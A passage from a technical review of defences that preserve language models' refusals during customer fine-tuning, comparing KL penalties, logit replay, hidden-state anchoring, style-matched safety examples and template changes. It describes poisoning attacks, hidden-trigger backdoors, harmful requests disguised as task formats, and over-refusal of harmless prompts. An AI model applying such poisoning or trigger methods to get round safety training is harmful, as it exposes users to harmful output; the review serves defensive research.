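The gradients help explain the difference. For a KL penalty, the gradient with respect to a token's logit is

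p_tuned(z) − p_ref(z)

The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logit of token z is p_tuned(z) − 1 if z is the token in the written answer, and p_tuned(z) otherwise. Suppose the reference model begins its refusals with "I" 60% of the time and "Sorry" 30% of the time, and the written answer begins with "I". Cross-entropy lowers the probability of every other token, including "Sorry", even though "Sorry" also begins a refusal. Its gradient reaches zero only when "I" has a probability of 1. The KL gradient is zero once the tuned model matches the reference model's probabilities, including 0.6 for "I" and 0.3 for "Sorry".

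Cross-entropy on answers sampled from the reference model matches the KL penalty on average, and more examples would reduce the noise. This fits the finding that cross-entropy needed many more examples. But the safe answers in this experiment came from a dataset, so the comparison changes both how much information each token carries and whose refusals the model learns. Yi and colleagues did not try cross-entropy on the model's own sampled refusals, which would separate the two effects. Memorisation may also matter, since a model can learn ten fixed answers in a run of 1,000 steps, after which they do little to preserve refusals in general.

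### Matching stored outputs without a projection

SafeGrad's low scores come from the KL penalty and the projection together, and Yi and colleagues never ran the penalty alone. With 20% harmful data, the score was 32.7% for interleaved refusals with neither component, 11.7% for cross-entropy with the projection, and 4.4% for KL with the projection. Both components therefore seem to help, although interleaving also gives the refusals less weight than a separate anchor gradient at every step does. The missing run matters to providers because the penalty alone would be simpler to add to an existing training system.

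The closest substitute comes from *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025), which treats the loss of refusals as a case of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an earlier skill while it learns a new one. The paper treats safety training as the first task and fine-tuning on the customer's data as the second. It then applies methods from continual learning, the field that studies how models learn tasks in sequence.

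Their most reliable remedy was Dark Experience Replay. Before fine-tuning, the provider runs the safety-trained model on a set of harmful requests with refusals and stores its logits z. During fine-tuning, the method replays these examples and minimises

L = L_task + λ × (average over stored examples of ‖logits_tuned(x) − z‖²)

Penalizing the squared error of logit changes is a slightly stricter form of distribution matching and involves no projection. For small changes, KL divergence is about half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability under the reference model. Squared error weights every token equally, so it also limits changes in tokens that the model would almost never produce.

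Alssum and colleagues compared it with three other methods that help separate the possible causes of its success. A-GEM stores the same kind of examples but uses them only for a projection like SafeGrad's, with no term that pulls the model back. Learning without Forgetting stores no safety examples. It keeps the model's last internal state close to the original's on the customer's own data, so it is a form of task-data anchoring. Elastic Weight Consolidation also stores no safety examples, and penalises changes to individual weights in proportion to their estimated importance for safety.

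They first trained Llama 2 7B to refuse, using 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it on mathematics, sentiment classification or code. The stored set was 5% of the size of the task data, or 250 to 500 examples. The table gives harmful scores (%):

| Method | Maths, benign | Sentiment, benign | Code, benign | Maths, 10% harmful | Sentiment, 10% harmful | Code, 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
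| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 | 76.7 | 78.3 | 86.9 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 6.8 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 | not run | not run | not run |

Matching was therefore enough without a projection on both kinds of data, while a projection alone was enough only on benign data. Dark Experience Replay also remained effective when more of the training data was harmful, scoring 4.8% on mathematics with 30% harmful data. It would be reasonable to infer that the KL penalty also accounts for most of SafeGrad's effect, but the models, the loss and the training data all differ.

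A-GEM's success on benign data is hard to reconcile with Yi and colleagues' account of where gradient conflict comes from. A-GEM differs from ordinary fine-tuning only when the two gradients conflict. Since it reduced the harmful score from 66.0% to 0.9% on benign mathematics, the gradients must have conflicted often. The cosine of 0.02 may be an average over many batches, some with cosines well below zero.

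Learning without Forgetting uses task data as anchors, while Dark Experience Replay uses stored harmful requests. Their similar results at lower levels of poisoning are weak evidence that the two choices are about equally good, because Learning without Forgetting's harmful scores on benign and poisoned data are identical to the decimal on all three tasks, which may be a copying error. The results at higher levels of poisoning are more informative. On mathematics, Learning without Forgetting's harmful score rose to 55.6% with 20% harmful data and 59.9% with 30%, while Dark Experience Replay's stayed below 5%. Another advantage of stored harmful requests is that their content doesn't change with the customer's file.

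Two other comparisons deal with KL itself. *Selective Generalization*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, separately tested a KL penalty on alignment data and gradient projection, in models trained on data that spreads bad behaviour beyond the task. On a dataset of bad medical advice, the KL penalty limited this spread better than interleaving did while the model learned the task, and other researchers independently found the same. *Selective Generalization* also reports that longer training with the penalty further eased the trade-off between learning the task and limiting the spread.

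*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports a less favourable result. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on medicine, law and code in turn, and scored it out of 100 on a mixture of refusals, truthfulness and lack of social bias. Their own projection, which keeps updates away from directions in the weights that matter for safety, gave 82.4. Adding a KL penalty on 500 safety examples raised this only to 83.7. The projection had left little damage for the penalty to prevent, and the penalty's reference was the model from the previous stage, not the original, so it could not undo earlier losses. They did not test the penalty without the projection. Reversing the penalty from KL(reference, tuned) to KL(tuned, reference) lowered the safety score by 1.8 points.

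### Carry-over to requests from other sources

Yi and colleagues took their harmful training examples, trusted anchors and test requests from one dataset, BeaverTails. The anchors and test requests are different prompts, so the anchors' effect must have carried over to new prompts to some extent. But the two sets are similar in style and cover the same kinds of harm, which may partly explain the score near 4% with ten anchors.

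Alssum and colleagues took their stored examples from WildJailbreak, their poisoned examples from BeaverTails, and their test requests from three other collections, AdvBench, DirectHarm and HEx-PHI. The low scores in the table are averages over those three, so the stored examples clearly preserved safety on requests from outside their own source. A small number of examples was enough here too. With 10% harmful data in the mathematics file, the score was 3.5% with 50 stored examples, 2.4% with 150 and 2.3% with 250.

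Carry-over was easier in this experiment because the stored examples came from the same dataset used to train the model to refuse. Many providers have the safety data for their own models and could do the same, but a company that fine-tunes someone else's open model usually can't.

SafeGrad did much worse when other researchers tested it. *SPARD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on mathematics data with harmful examples added, equal to 10% of the original data. The harmful examples came from BeaverTails, LatHarmful and reworded versions of each. GPT-4o-mini rated the models' answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5, and anything above 2 counted as harmful. On average, Qwen2.5 7B answered 30.2% of the requests harmfully after training with SafeGrad, compared with 87.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 19.0% before any fine-tuning. For Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 71.8%,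 91.4% and 30.6%. SafeGrad gave the Llama model almost no protection against the reworded LatHarmful examples. After training on them, the model answered 98.4% of the matching test requests harmfully.

Some caution is needed here because Chen, Jiang and colleagues were presenting a competing method and used five times Yi and colleagues' learning rate. Their judge was also stricter, as the scores of the untuned models show. But the original model's score cannot explain a rise from 12.0% to 98.4%. SafeGrad's near-constant 4% evidently depends on the model, the attack data and the training settings.

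Safety can also erode gradually on benign data. Guo, Wu and Yiu tested SafeGrad on their sequence of medicine, law and code. Its safety score fell from 91.4 to 84.1 after the first stage, 76.2 after the second and 67.4 after the third. Ordinary fine-tuning ended at 43.6. Because the score is a composite, it is hard to say how much of the loss was in refusals, but a provider whose customers repeatedly fine-tune the same model should not expect the anchors to preserve its safety indefinitely.

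### Refusals of harmless requests

A defence can achieve a low harmful score by making the model refuse too much. Yi and colleagues did not measure refusals of harmless requests, so their results can't rule this out. Alssum and colleagues did, using three sets of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as questions about "killing" a computer program. After training on poisoned data with Dark Experience Replay, models refused 8.9% to 16.1% of these questions, depending on the task. They refused about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.4% to 3.0% after Learning without Forgetting. Alssum and colleagues give no figure for the model before fine-tuning, so Dark Experience Replay may have added these refusals or only preserved them.

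Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, provide the missing baseline. They replayed the same 500 examples in two ways, matching the original model's logits or training with cross-entropy on written answers, with no projection in either case. The examples came from WildJailbreak: 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless ones with helpful answers. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept only requests that the original model already handled correctly. They then fine-tuned each model on three benign tasks in sequence (code, summaries in German and science questions). The table shows averages over three orders of the tasks, in percent:

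| Model | Training | Harmful score, HarmBench | Harmless requests refused, OR-Bench-Hard | Harmless requests refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 52.1 | 13.0 | 4.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Task data only | 69.6 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Mistral 7B | With logit matching | 46.7 | 18.1 | 7.9 |
| Mistral 7B | With written answers | 1.0 | 66.4 | 28.0 |
| Mistral 7B | With both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 17.3 |
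| Llama 3 8B | None | 5.8 | 72.4 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Task data only | 38.3 | 11.1 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | With logit matching | 4.9 | 74.9 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | With written answers | 1.2 | 77.2 | 24.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | With both | 1.4 | 72.3 | 10.5 |

Logit matching kept both models close to their original behavior, including their faults. Mistral still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three quarters of the harmless ones in OR-Bench-Hard. Written answers made Mistral much safer than the original, but also made it refuse two thirds of the harmless requests in the same test. The models' accuracy on their new tasks was similar under all of these methods, so task tests alone would not have revealed these differences.

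This qualifies Yi and colleagues' preference for KL over cross-entropy. Matching the original model is the better choice when that model already behaves as the provider wants and the aim is to preserve that behavior, but it is a poor way to repair a model. If the original often complies with harmful requests, as Mistral did, anchoring on 350 requests that it refuses won't make it refuse the rest.

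The results are also good evidence that the effect carries over to prompts outside the anchor set, because Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not do the original safety training for Mistral or Llama, and they drew the tests and the anchors from different datasets. On three further sets of harmful requests, Llama trained with logit matching had harmful scores of 1.1%, 2.3% and 2.9%, each slightly below the original model's. Training on task data alone gave 12.8%, 25.3% and 28.6%, averaged over six task orders. Matching the original model on a few hundred prompts therefore preserved its behaviour well beyond those prompts, at least when the task data was benign.

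Adjusting the proportion of harmless examples in the replay set gives some control over excessive refusals. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used logit matching and written answers together on Mistral, reducing harmful requests from 70% to 50% of the mix lowered refusals on OR-Bench-Hard by 11 to 15 points but raised the harmful score by 1 to 6 points. They tried this on only two task orders.

### Choosing the requests

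Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget*, studied which safety examples give the most protection when a provider can include only a few. They mixed safety examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with cross-entropy. A classifier had sorted the safety examples into four types, according to whether the instruction was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal. When they added 50 examples of a single type, refusals of harmful instructions reduced harm the most. Safe but compliant answers to harmful instructions worked less well, as did both kinds of answer to harmless instructions.

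The second factor was variety. Pham and colleagues labelled the examples by category of harm and drew equally from every category, taking only refusals of harmful instructions. They compared this with random selection, testing both on attack prompts from SALAD-Bench, a large public test set. With 150 examples, random selection gave a harmful score of 27.4% and balanced selection 20.4%. With 500 examples, the gap narrowed to 8.7% versus 7.8%, and the reported uncertainties overlap. Quantity mattered more than selection over much of this range, since 250 random examples (14.4%) beat 150 balanced ones. But refusals of harmless requests also rose with the number of examples, which is the argument for choosing a small set well.

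The abstract reports a reduction in harmfulness of up to 41% with only 0.05% more data. The result that matches the 41% reduction used 100 examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000. That is still a small addition, but it is ten times as large as stated.

These results apply less directly to a KL penalty. Pham and colleagues' main model appears to be the base version of Llama 2, without safety training, so the examples taught it to refuse instead of preserving refusals it already had. With a KL penalty, an anchor helps only if the reference model refuses the request, so a provider should run the reference model on each candidate and discard the requests it answers harmfully. Variety probably still matters, but Yi and colleagues, who used ten anchors, did not compare sets that covered different kinds of harm, so their results don't show how much.

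How well safety examples work also depends on how closely they resemble the customer's file. Chen, Jiang and colleagues chose safety examples by their similarity to the closest example in a mathematics file that contained BeaverTails attack data. They trained on the chosen examples with cross-entropy and a projection of their own. The harmful score fell from 68.8% for the least similar examples to 11.4% for fairly similar ones, then rose to 16.6% for the most similar. They attribute the rise to redundancy, since near-identical examples cover few kinds of harm. Averaged over all four sources of attack data, the harmful score was 9.5% when they selected for both similarity and variety, 15.9% when they selected at random, and 16.5% when they selected for similarity alone.

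The closest example in the file could be one of the harmful requests, so the effect may come more from resembling the attack than the mathematics. If so, that is another reason to expect better results when anchors and attacks share a source, as they did in SafeGrad's original tests. A provider can measure similarity to a customer's file once it arrives, but a fixed collection has to work for attacks that nobody has seen yet. Scores stayed flat as the number of anchors fell from 200 to ten, which suggests that such a collection could be very small, perhaps even a single harmful request, if the model's refusals change together.

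## Anchoring on a single harmful request

*Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, ICML, 2026) introduces Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), which reduces the anchor set to one harmful request. SafeGrad also uses harmful requests as anchors, but SBR compares the two models one step before they produce probabilities, and only at the point just before the answer begins.

### Matching the last hidden state

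A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer updates a list of numbers called the hidden state, which has 4,096 entries in this model. At the last token of the prompt, the final layer's hidden state h determines the first token of the answer. Every token t in the vocabulary has a vector w_t, and the model computes

logit(t) = h · w_t

before converting the logits into probabilities. SBR stores the original model's h for each anchor before fine-tuning starts, then minimises

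L = L_task + λ × (average over anchor prompts x of ‖h_tuned(x) − h_ref(x)‖²)

with λ set to 50. The provider doesn't have to run the reference model again during training, and with eight anchors the extra computation was only about 7%.

Lu and colleagues call this last step a geometric bottleneck. Many different weight changes can make a model harmful, but each has to change the final hidden state to change the next token.

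If the token vectors stay frozen, as Lu and colleagues assume, a perfect match under SBR is also a perfect match of the first token's distribution, because identical hidden states give identical probabilities. The reverse is also true if the vectors vary in enough directions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) restates a theorem that, under this condition, two models with equal next-token probabilities have hidden states related by an invertible linear map. When both models share the same token vectors, that map leaves the states unchanged, so they are equal.

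The two penalties differ when the match is imperfect. SBR penalises movement of the hidden state equally in every direction, whereas KL divergence changes little when the movement affects only unlikely tokens. Suppose a model can only refuse or comply, and training lowers the logit for refusing by 2 relative to complying. If the original model refused with probability 0.5, the probability falls to 0.12 and KL(reference, tuned) is 0.43. If it refused with probability 0.999, the probability falls to 0.993 and the divergence is 0.004, about a hundredth as much. If the same movement of the hidden state caused both changes, SBR would penalise them equally.

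SBR can therefore resist the erosion of a confident refusal before the KL divergence changes much. But it also resists changes that don't affect the answer. Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence does not in general guarantee similar hidden states. Their proof relies on the same effect, because it constructs two models that become ever more certain of the same tokens, but it also gives the models different token vectors.

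### Results with eight anchors and with one

In the main experiments, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA for 20 passes through datasets of 1,000 examples (700 in the general-instruction dataset), a tenth of them harmful. They used eight anchors and tested the models on 1,000 harmful requests. The table compares SBR with Qi and colleagues' constraint on opening tokens and three other defences. Lisa limits how far the weights drift, Vaccine prepares the model beforehand to tolerate shifts in its internal states, and Booster penalises harmful gradient directions. All columns except the last give harmful scores (%).

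| Method | Sentiment | News | Mathematics | General instructions | Average | Average task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 | 74.2 | 70.70 | 78.07 |
| Qi and colleagues' constraint | 25.9 | 30.1 | 20.7 | 23.7 | 25.10 | 76.04 |
| Lisa | 52.5 | 58.7 | 40.4 | 58.2 | 52.45 | 73.50 |
| Vaccine | 61.4 | 61.5 | 64.3 | 62.9 | 62.53 | 73.34 |
| Booster | 59.8 | 63.7 | 71.5 | 54.3 | 62.33 | 73.66 |
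| SBR | 5.8 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 5.68 | 78.17 |

SBR did not reduce average task performance. It also remained effective when Lu and colleagues varied the harmful share of the sentiment file from 5% to 30%. Harmful scores averaged 6.35% on Llama 3.1 8B, 6.10% on Qwen2.5 7B and 7.28% on Gemma 1.1 7B, and the highest single score was 10.3%.

Lu and colleagues then varied the number of anchors, drawing them at random and repeating each setting three times. A single anchor lowered the harmful score on the sentiment task from 67.8% to about 6%, roughly the same as with eight. They keep eight as the default because task accuracy was highest there. They also conclude that the content of the anchor doesn't matter, though three draws are few for that conclusion. SafeGrad's smallest anchor set had ten anchors.

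None of the other methods in the table matches the model's outputs on separate harmful requests, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of harmful anchors from the benefit of matching hidden states. Including a KL penalty on the same eight requests would have separated the two. Every file contained at least 5% harmful examples, so the experiments do not cover benign files. Lu and colleagues also did not test whether SBR makes a model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

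### Why the layer matters

Matching the hidden state at an earlier layer hardly helped. The harmful score was 76.8% with the penalty at layer 2 and 55.9% at layer 30, but 5.8% at layer 32, the last layer. Lu and colleagues explain that when an earlier layer is held in place, training uses later layers to produce the harmful answer anyway. Scale may also contribute, because hidden states usually grow larger from layer to layer and a λ chosen for the last layer may be too weak for earlier ones.

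Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found the same kind of workaround when they froze layers. They fine-tuned models on harmful examples, then copied the original model's hidden state into the damaged model, one layer at a time, to see where this restored refusals. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying began to restore refusals near the middle of the network. They then froze the first 18 of the 32 layers and repeated the fine-tuning with 100 harmful examples. Refusals still fell from at least 92% to at most 1%, and copying now restored them only from layer 27 or 28 onward. Freezing did preserve refusals when they used only five or ten harmful examples, so the workaround depends on the number of examples.

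Because the penalty is on the last layer, no later layer can undo its effect. But it covers only the first token of the answer to each anchor, so training could still change the model's behaviour on other requests or later in an answer.

### Do other requests stay with the anchor?

Lu and colleagues explain carry-over by where the original model represents harmful requests. They used a question about making a bomb as the anchor and measured the distance from its final hidden state to those of 100 other harmful requests and 100 harmless prompts. The mean squared distance was about 2.5 for the harmful requests and 6.8 for the harmless ones. They infer that refusals share one small region of hidden space and that holding one point in place stabilises the area around it, while harmless prompts are too far away to be affected.

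This is a weak test because all the harmless prompts came from SST-2, a dataset for classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The final hidden state encodes the next token. For those prompts, that token is the start of a label such as "positive", while a question usually gets a sentence in reply. The gap may therefore reflect the type of answer as much as harmfulness. Harmless questions with similar wording would be a better comparison.

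Lee and colleagues provide better evidence for a shared region. They copied late-layer hidden states from the original model into a damaged one. This restored refusal even when the states came from a different harmful request, but not when they came from a harmless prompt. The original model's late-layer states for different refused requests are therefore largely interchangeable.

This still doesn't explain why the other requests stay there during training. Two prompts can start with nearly identical hidden states and move apart if an update to the weights affects them differently. Many updates could do this, because LoRA with Lu and colleagues' settings trains about 42 million parameters in Llama 3.1 8B, while one anchor constrains a hidden state of only 4,096 numbers. In arguing against earlier defences, Lu and colleagues also ran eight attacks, each restricted to different, randomly chosen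 directions in the weights, and every one pushed the harmful score above 65%. If harmful updates are that easy to find, some of them presumably leave one anchor's hidden state almost unchanged. Carry-over must then depend on which updates training makes.

An appendix to *Safety Anchor* plots the hidden states after fine-tuning with SBR, projected onto two dimensions. The harmful requests still cluster around the anchor. Lu and colleagues call these requests unseen, but they sampled them from the attack's training data. It is more impressive that the requests stayed near the anchor when training had pushed the model to comply with them, but the plot is weak evidence about requests outside that data. The appendix also gives no distances after training and no matching plot for ordinary fine-tuning, and the projection can hide movement in other dimensions. The low harmful scores on 1,000 separate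 test requests are stronger evidence that other requests stayed near the anchor.

Another possible explanation is that training on one refusal changes the weights in much the same way as training on many, so a penalty on one anchor would also oppose many of the updates that weaken other refusals. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradient from one refusal with the average gradient over 256 and found an overlap of 0.75 to 0.94 across four models, where 1 means that the main directions coincide. This evidence fits the problem better than distances between hidden states do, because it concerns how prompts move. However, the paper measured cross-entropy gradients on whole refusals, not SBR's gradient, and did not compare the overlap with that for harmless answers.

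The hidden-trigger test is a more demanding check of carry-over. Lu and colleagues paired half of the harmful requests in the training file with refusals and added a trigger to the other half, which kept their harmful answers. In principle, a model can learn to comply only with triggered requests without changing its response to the anchors, which contain no trigger, so the penalty would not necessarily prevent this. Yet the harmful score on triggered requests was 4.70% with SBR, compared with 65.68% after ordinary fine-tuning and 16.90% with Qi and colleagues' constraint. Task accuracy was 92.89%, about one point below ordinary fine-tuning. SBR evidently also affected requests that the attack had separated from the anchors, though only by a short addition to the text.

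### After the first token

The model uses the final layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt only to predict the first token of its answer. To predict later tokens, it uses the states that earlier layers computed for the prompt. SBR therefore directly preserves only how the answer to an anchor begins. The rest of the answer may stay safe because a model that starts to refuse usually continues, and because keeping the state's 4,096 numbers close to their original values probably also preserves much of the computation that produces them.

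After fine-tuning, a model can start an answer with a refusal and then give harmful content. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, without a defence, on harmful cybersecurity examples and then gave it 110 harmful requests. The model's initial probability of refusing was above 0.9 for 32 of them. In 22 of those 32 cases, the answer opened with a refusal and then turned harmful.

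Tian and colleagues also compared penalties that cover different parts of the answer. They fine-tuned five models on 300 harmful examples, using eight harmful requests from AdvBench as anchors. The table shows how often the models then complied with requests for harmful code, averaged over the five models and three test sets. It also includes SBR as a separate baseline.

| Defence | Harmful answers (%) |
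|---|---|
| None | 95.08 |
| SBR | 73.06 |
| KL(tuned, reference) at the first token | 71.91 |
| The same, plus cross-entropy on the first token of a written refusal | 61.68 |
| Cross-entropy on the whole written refusal, without KL | 43.34 |
| KL at the first token, plus cross-entropy on the whole refusal | 23.05 |

SBR and the first-token KL penalty performed almost equally, as one would expect if both mainly preserve the opening of the answer. This suggests that the choice between hidden states and probabilities matters less than how much of the answer the penalty covers. With the same eight anchors, extending the cross-entropy from the first token to the whole refusal cut harmful answers from 61.68% to 23.05%. Strengthening the first-token penalty was not a reliable alternative. On Llama 3.1 8B, raising its weight from 0.6 to 1.5 lowered the rate of harmful answers from 76.67% to 47.22%,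 but raising it to 3.0 increased the rate to 92.39%. Each setting had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

In the best result, the fine-tuned models gave fewer harmful answers than the original models, which answered 52.03% of these requests harmfully. The written refusal evidently taught them to refuse more. It did not make them over-cautious on XSTest, where they refused 2.73% of harmless requests, compared with 4.34% for the original models. However, Tian and colleagues counted broken or irrelevant answers as failed attacks, which can make a defence look safer than it is. They also did not test KL over the whole refusal, so it is unknown whether distribution matching could achieve the same result with eight anchors.

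### Other kinds of harmful request

Like Yi and colleagues, Lu and colleagues drew their attack data, anchors and test requests from separate parts of BeaverTails, so the subjects overlap. For example, the 24 candidate anchors and the published sample of attack requests both include questions about making bombs and methamphetamine. The score of about 6% with one anchor therefore shows that the anchor's effect carries over to new questions from the same collection.

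SBR did much worse in Tian and colleagues' experiment, which tested a different kind of request. On the HarmBench portion of the test, Llama 3.1 8B answered 48.5% of requests harmfully after training with SBR, compared with 97.0% without a defence and 25.3% before fine-tuning. SBR did not protect Mistral 7B, which answered 97.0% of requests harmfully with it and 95.0% without it. The different kind of request is only one possible cause, because Tian and colleagues also trained on wholly harmful data, used 20 times Lu and colleagues' learning rate, and were presenting a competing method. Still, the results contradict the claim in the plain-language summary of *Safety Anchor* that a model with SBR remains safe however its internal settings change.

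The choice of request may also matter more when there is only one. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, which raised its rate of harmful answers to 95.2%, and then tried to repair it by training on a single refusal. The rate fell to 0.6% when the refused request was about illegal activity, 12.4% when it was about hate and violence, and 16.4% when it was about malware. Three requests that were more general each brought it to between 0.0% and 0.3%. The repair used cross-entropy training after the harmful fine-tuning, not a penalty during it, and with one example per category, the differences could come from wording as much as subject. The results still cast doubt on the idea that any harmful request will work. A provider using SBR loses little by keeping the default of eight anchors and choosing requests about different kinds of harm.

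Neither Lu and colleagues nor Tian and colleagues separately tested carry-over to requests in other languages or to harmful requests written in the format of the customer's task. The second gap matters because fine-tuning teaches the model how to respond to that format. A harmful request in a sentiment-classification prompt resembles both the anchors and the harmless prompts in Lu and colleagues' comparison, and the distances they measured don't show which group it would stay with during training.

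## Writing anchor prompts in the format of the user's data

A customer's fine-tuning data often puts every request in the same form. In data for a legal drafting tool, for example, every prompt might begin "Create a legal document to" and end with a harmless task, and every response might be a full answer. The model may then learn to answer whatever follows that opening. It could comply with a harmful request in that form and still refuse the same request in plain words. Harmful anchor prompts from a public collection don't share that form, so they might not prevent this.

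### Rewriting the safety examples

Eiras, Petrov and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Do as I do (safely)* (2025). The provider takes harmful requests with safe answers, rewrites them to mimic the format and prompting style of the customer's data, and interleaves them with the task data. They found that this restored safety better than existing defences, with similar task performance.

Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) tested this method and a similar one of their own, SafeStyle, in *When Style Breaks Safety*. To build their task data, they had GPT-4o reduce instructions to their core, such as "Explain the role of analytics in marketing", and then put the chosen style in front to get "Create a legal document to explain the role of analytics in marketing." SafeStyle adds the same opening to 50 harmful requests and pairs them with refusals. If the customer's file mixes many styles, GPT-4o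 instead works some of the file's common style phrases into each safety example.

They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 harmless instructions in one of six styles, then tested them on 2,134 harmful requests from seven public collections and used GPT-4o to judge the responses. The table shows the percentage-point change in Llama 3.1 8B's harmful score for requests in the training style and in their original wording. The last row shows results for Qi and colleagues' constraint on opening tokens, which uses only the task data.

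| Defence | News training, news-style requests | News training, original wording | Legal training, legal-style requests | Legal training, original wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +34.2 | +0.8 | +56.7 | +52.3 |
| Plain safety examples | +4.5 | −0.3 | +9.6 | −0.5 |
| Eiras and colleagues' rewriting | +7.3 | −0.4 | +8.6 | −0.5 |
| SafeStyle | −8.2 | −0.6 | −8.6 | −0.9 |
| Qi and colleagues' constraint | −1.0 | −0.1 | −6.5 | −0.6 |

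Without a defence, training on news hardly affected refusals of requests in their original wording, but it raised the harmful score on news-style requests by 34.2 points. A provider who tested only the original wording would have missed nearly all of the damage.

Plain safety examples prevented the damage on plainly worded requests but only part of it on requests in the training style. The gap was larger for Qwen2.5 3B, where legal training still caused a rise of 44.5 points with plain examples, compared with 70.5 without a defence. SafeStyle prevented the damage on both kinds of request. Refusals in the task's format therefore carried over to plain requests much better than plain refusals did to the task's format.

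The figures for original wording need some caution. In the same experiment, undefended news training raised the harmful score by only 1.6 points on average across all six styles. That average is compatible with a 34.2-point rise on news-style requests only if the model became safer in some of the other styles.

Eiras and colleagues' rewriting surprisingly did no better than plain examples, even though SafeStyle is based on the same idea. Xiao and colleagues don't explain the difference. Perhaps the rewritten examples didn't match the training style closely enough. The words don't seem to need to match exactly, though. After training on requests that began "Create a list to", models also became less safe on harmful requests that asked for a list in other words. Sharing only the word "Create" had a much smaller effect.

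SafeStyle does not seem to work by making the model refuse everything in the training style. Xiao and colleagues also measured how often a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4o's on harmless instructions in that style. After legal training, this rate rose by 29.7 points for Qwen with SafeStyle and 29.1 points without a defence. For Llama, it rose slightly less with SafeStyle (16.4 points) than without a defence (19.7 points).

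Rewriting matters less when the customer's file is already varied. Training Llama on Dolly, a public set of 15,000 general instructions, raised its harmful score on requests in their original wording by 41.6 points. When plain safety examples were added to the training, the score ended 3.7 points below its starting value, and with SafeStyle it ended 4.5 points below.

### Harmful requests posed as mathematics problems

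Adding more plain examples does not necessarily make a model refuse harmful requests written in the format of the user's data. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B Chat on GSM8K together with 2,483 harmful requests, mostly single-sentence commands, paired with safe answers. They tested it on DirectHarm4, which has 400 harmful commands in a similar style, and on GSM-Danger, which has 100 prompts that begin like a GSM8K problem and end with a harmful request.

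The safety examples lowered the harmful score on DirectHarm4 from 11.00% to 0.25%, below the original model's 2.75%. On GSM-Danger, the score fell only from 22% to 14%, still above the original model's 4%. The evidence is limited because it comes from a single training run and every GSM-Danger prompt is built around the same harmful request. But the original model refused nearly all of these prompts, so it could recognise them as harmful.

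### Changing the template after training

Lyu and colleagues propose making the prompts used after training differ from those used during it, rather than making the safety examples resemble the task data. A provider controls the template, the fixed text that surrounds every request, and can change it after training. Their method, Pure Tuning, Safe Testing, leaves a general safety instruction out of the template during fine-tuning and adds it when customers use the model.

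The table gives harmful scores (%) on DirectHarm4, averaged over three runs, after training Llama 2 7B Chat on GSM8K without safety examples. The Alpaca template adds the introductory wording that came with the Alpaca dataset.

| Template in training | Plain template in use | Alpaca template in use | Safety instruction in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 11.00 | 20.50 | 1.08 |
| Alpaca | 8.08 | 46.42 | 1.00 |
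| Safety instruction | 6.83 | 18.92 | 18.08 |

For each template used at test time, the harmful score was highest when the model had trained with that same template. The effect was largest for the safety instruction. Including it in training made it far less effective, presumably because the model had seen it in front of thousands of mathematics problems where it made no difference to the answer.

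However, changing the template does not guarantee safety. After training with the plain template, switching to the Alpaca template raised the harmful score from 11.00% to 20.50%. Training with one safety instruction and then using a different one also left the model noticeably less safe. The method depends on keeping safety instructions out of training.

Adding the safety instruction only when the model was used lowered accuracy slightly, to 30.0% of the mathematics problems from 33.5% when the instruction also appeared in training. The method also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose harmful score was 4.50% with the instruction only in use and 27.00% when it was also in training. It helped with the disguised requests in GSM-Danger too, where the model trained with the plain template and no safety examples had a harmful score of 5% when the safety instruction was in use.

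Xiao and colleagues obtained weaker results with later models. Even with the safety instruction added at inference, Llama 3.1 8B's harmful score rose by 17.2 points on news-style requests after news training and by 31.0 points on legal-style requests after legal training. The instruction did not protect Qwen2.5 3B after news training, as the score rose by 40.5 points with it and 39.7 points without a defence. A new template changes only the text around the request, so the request itself can still match the training data.

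### Marking refusals with a secret prefix

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, deliberately tie refusals to a particular form. The provider puts a prefix of 150 random tokens, kept secret from users, before each of its safety examples and mixes these examples with the customer's data. It later adds the same prefix to every request the model receives. The method adapts the hidden-trigger attack so that the trigger produces refusals instead of harmful answers.

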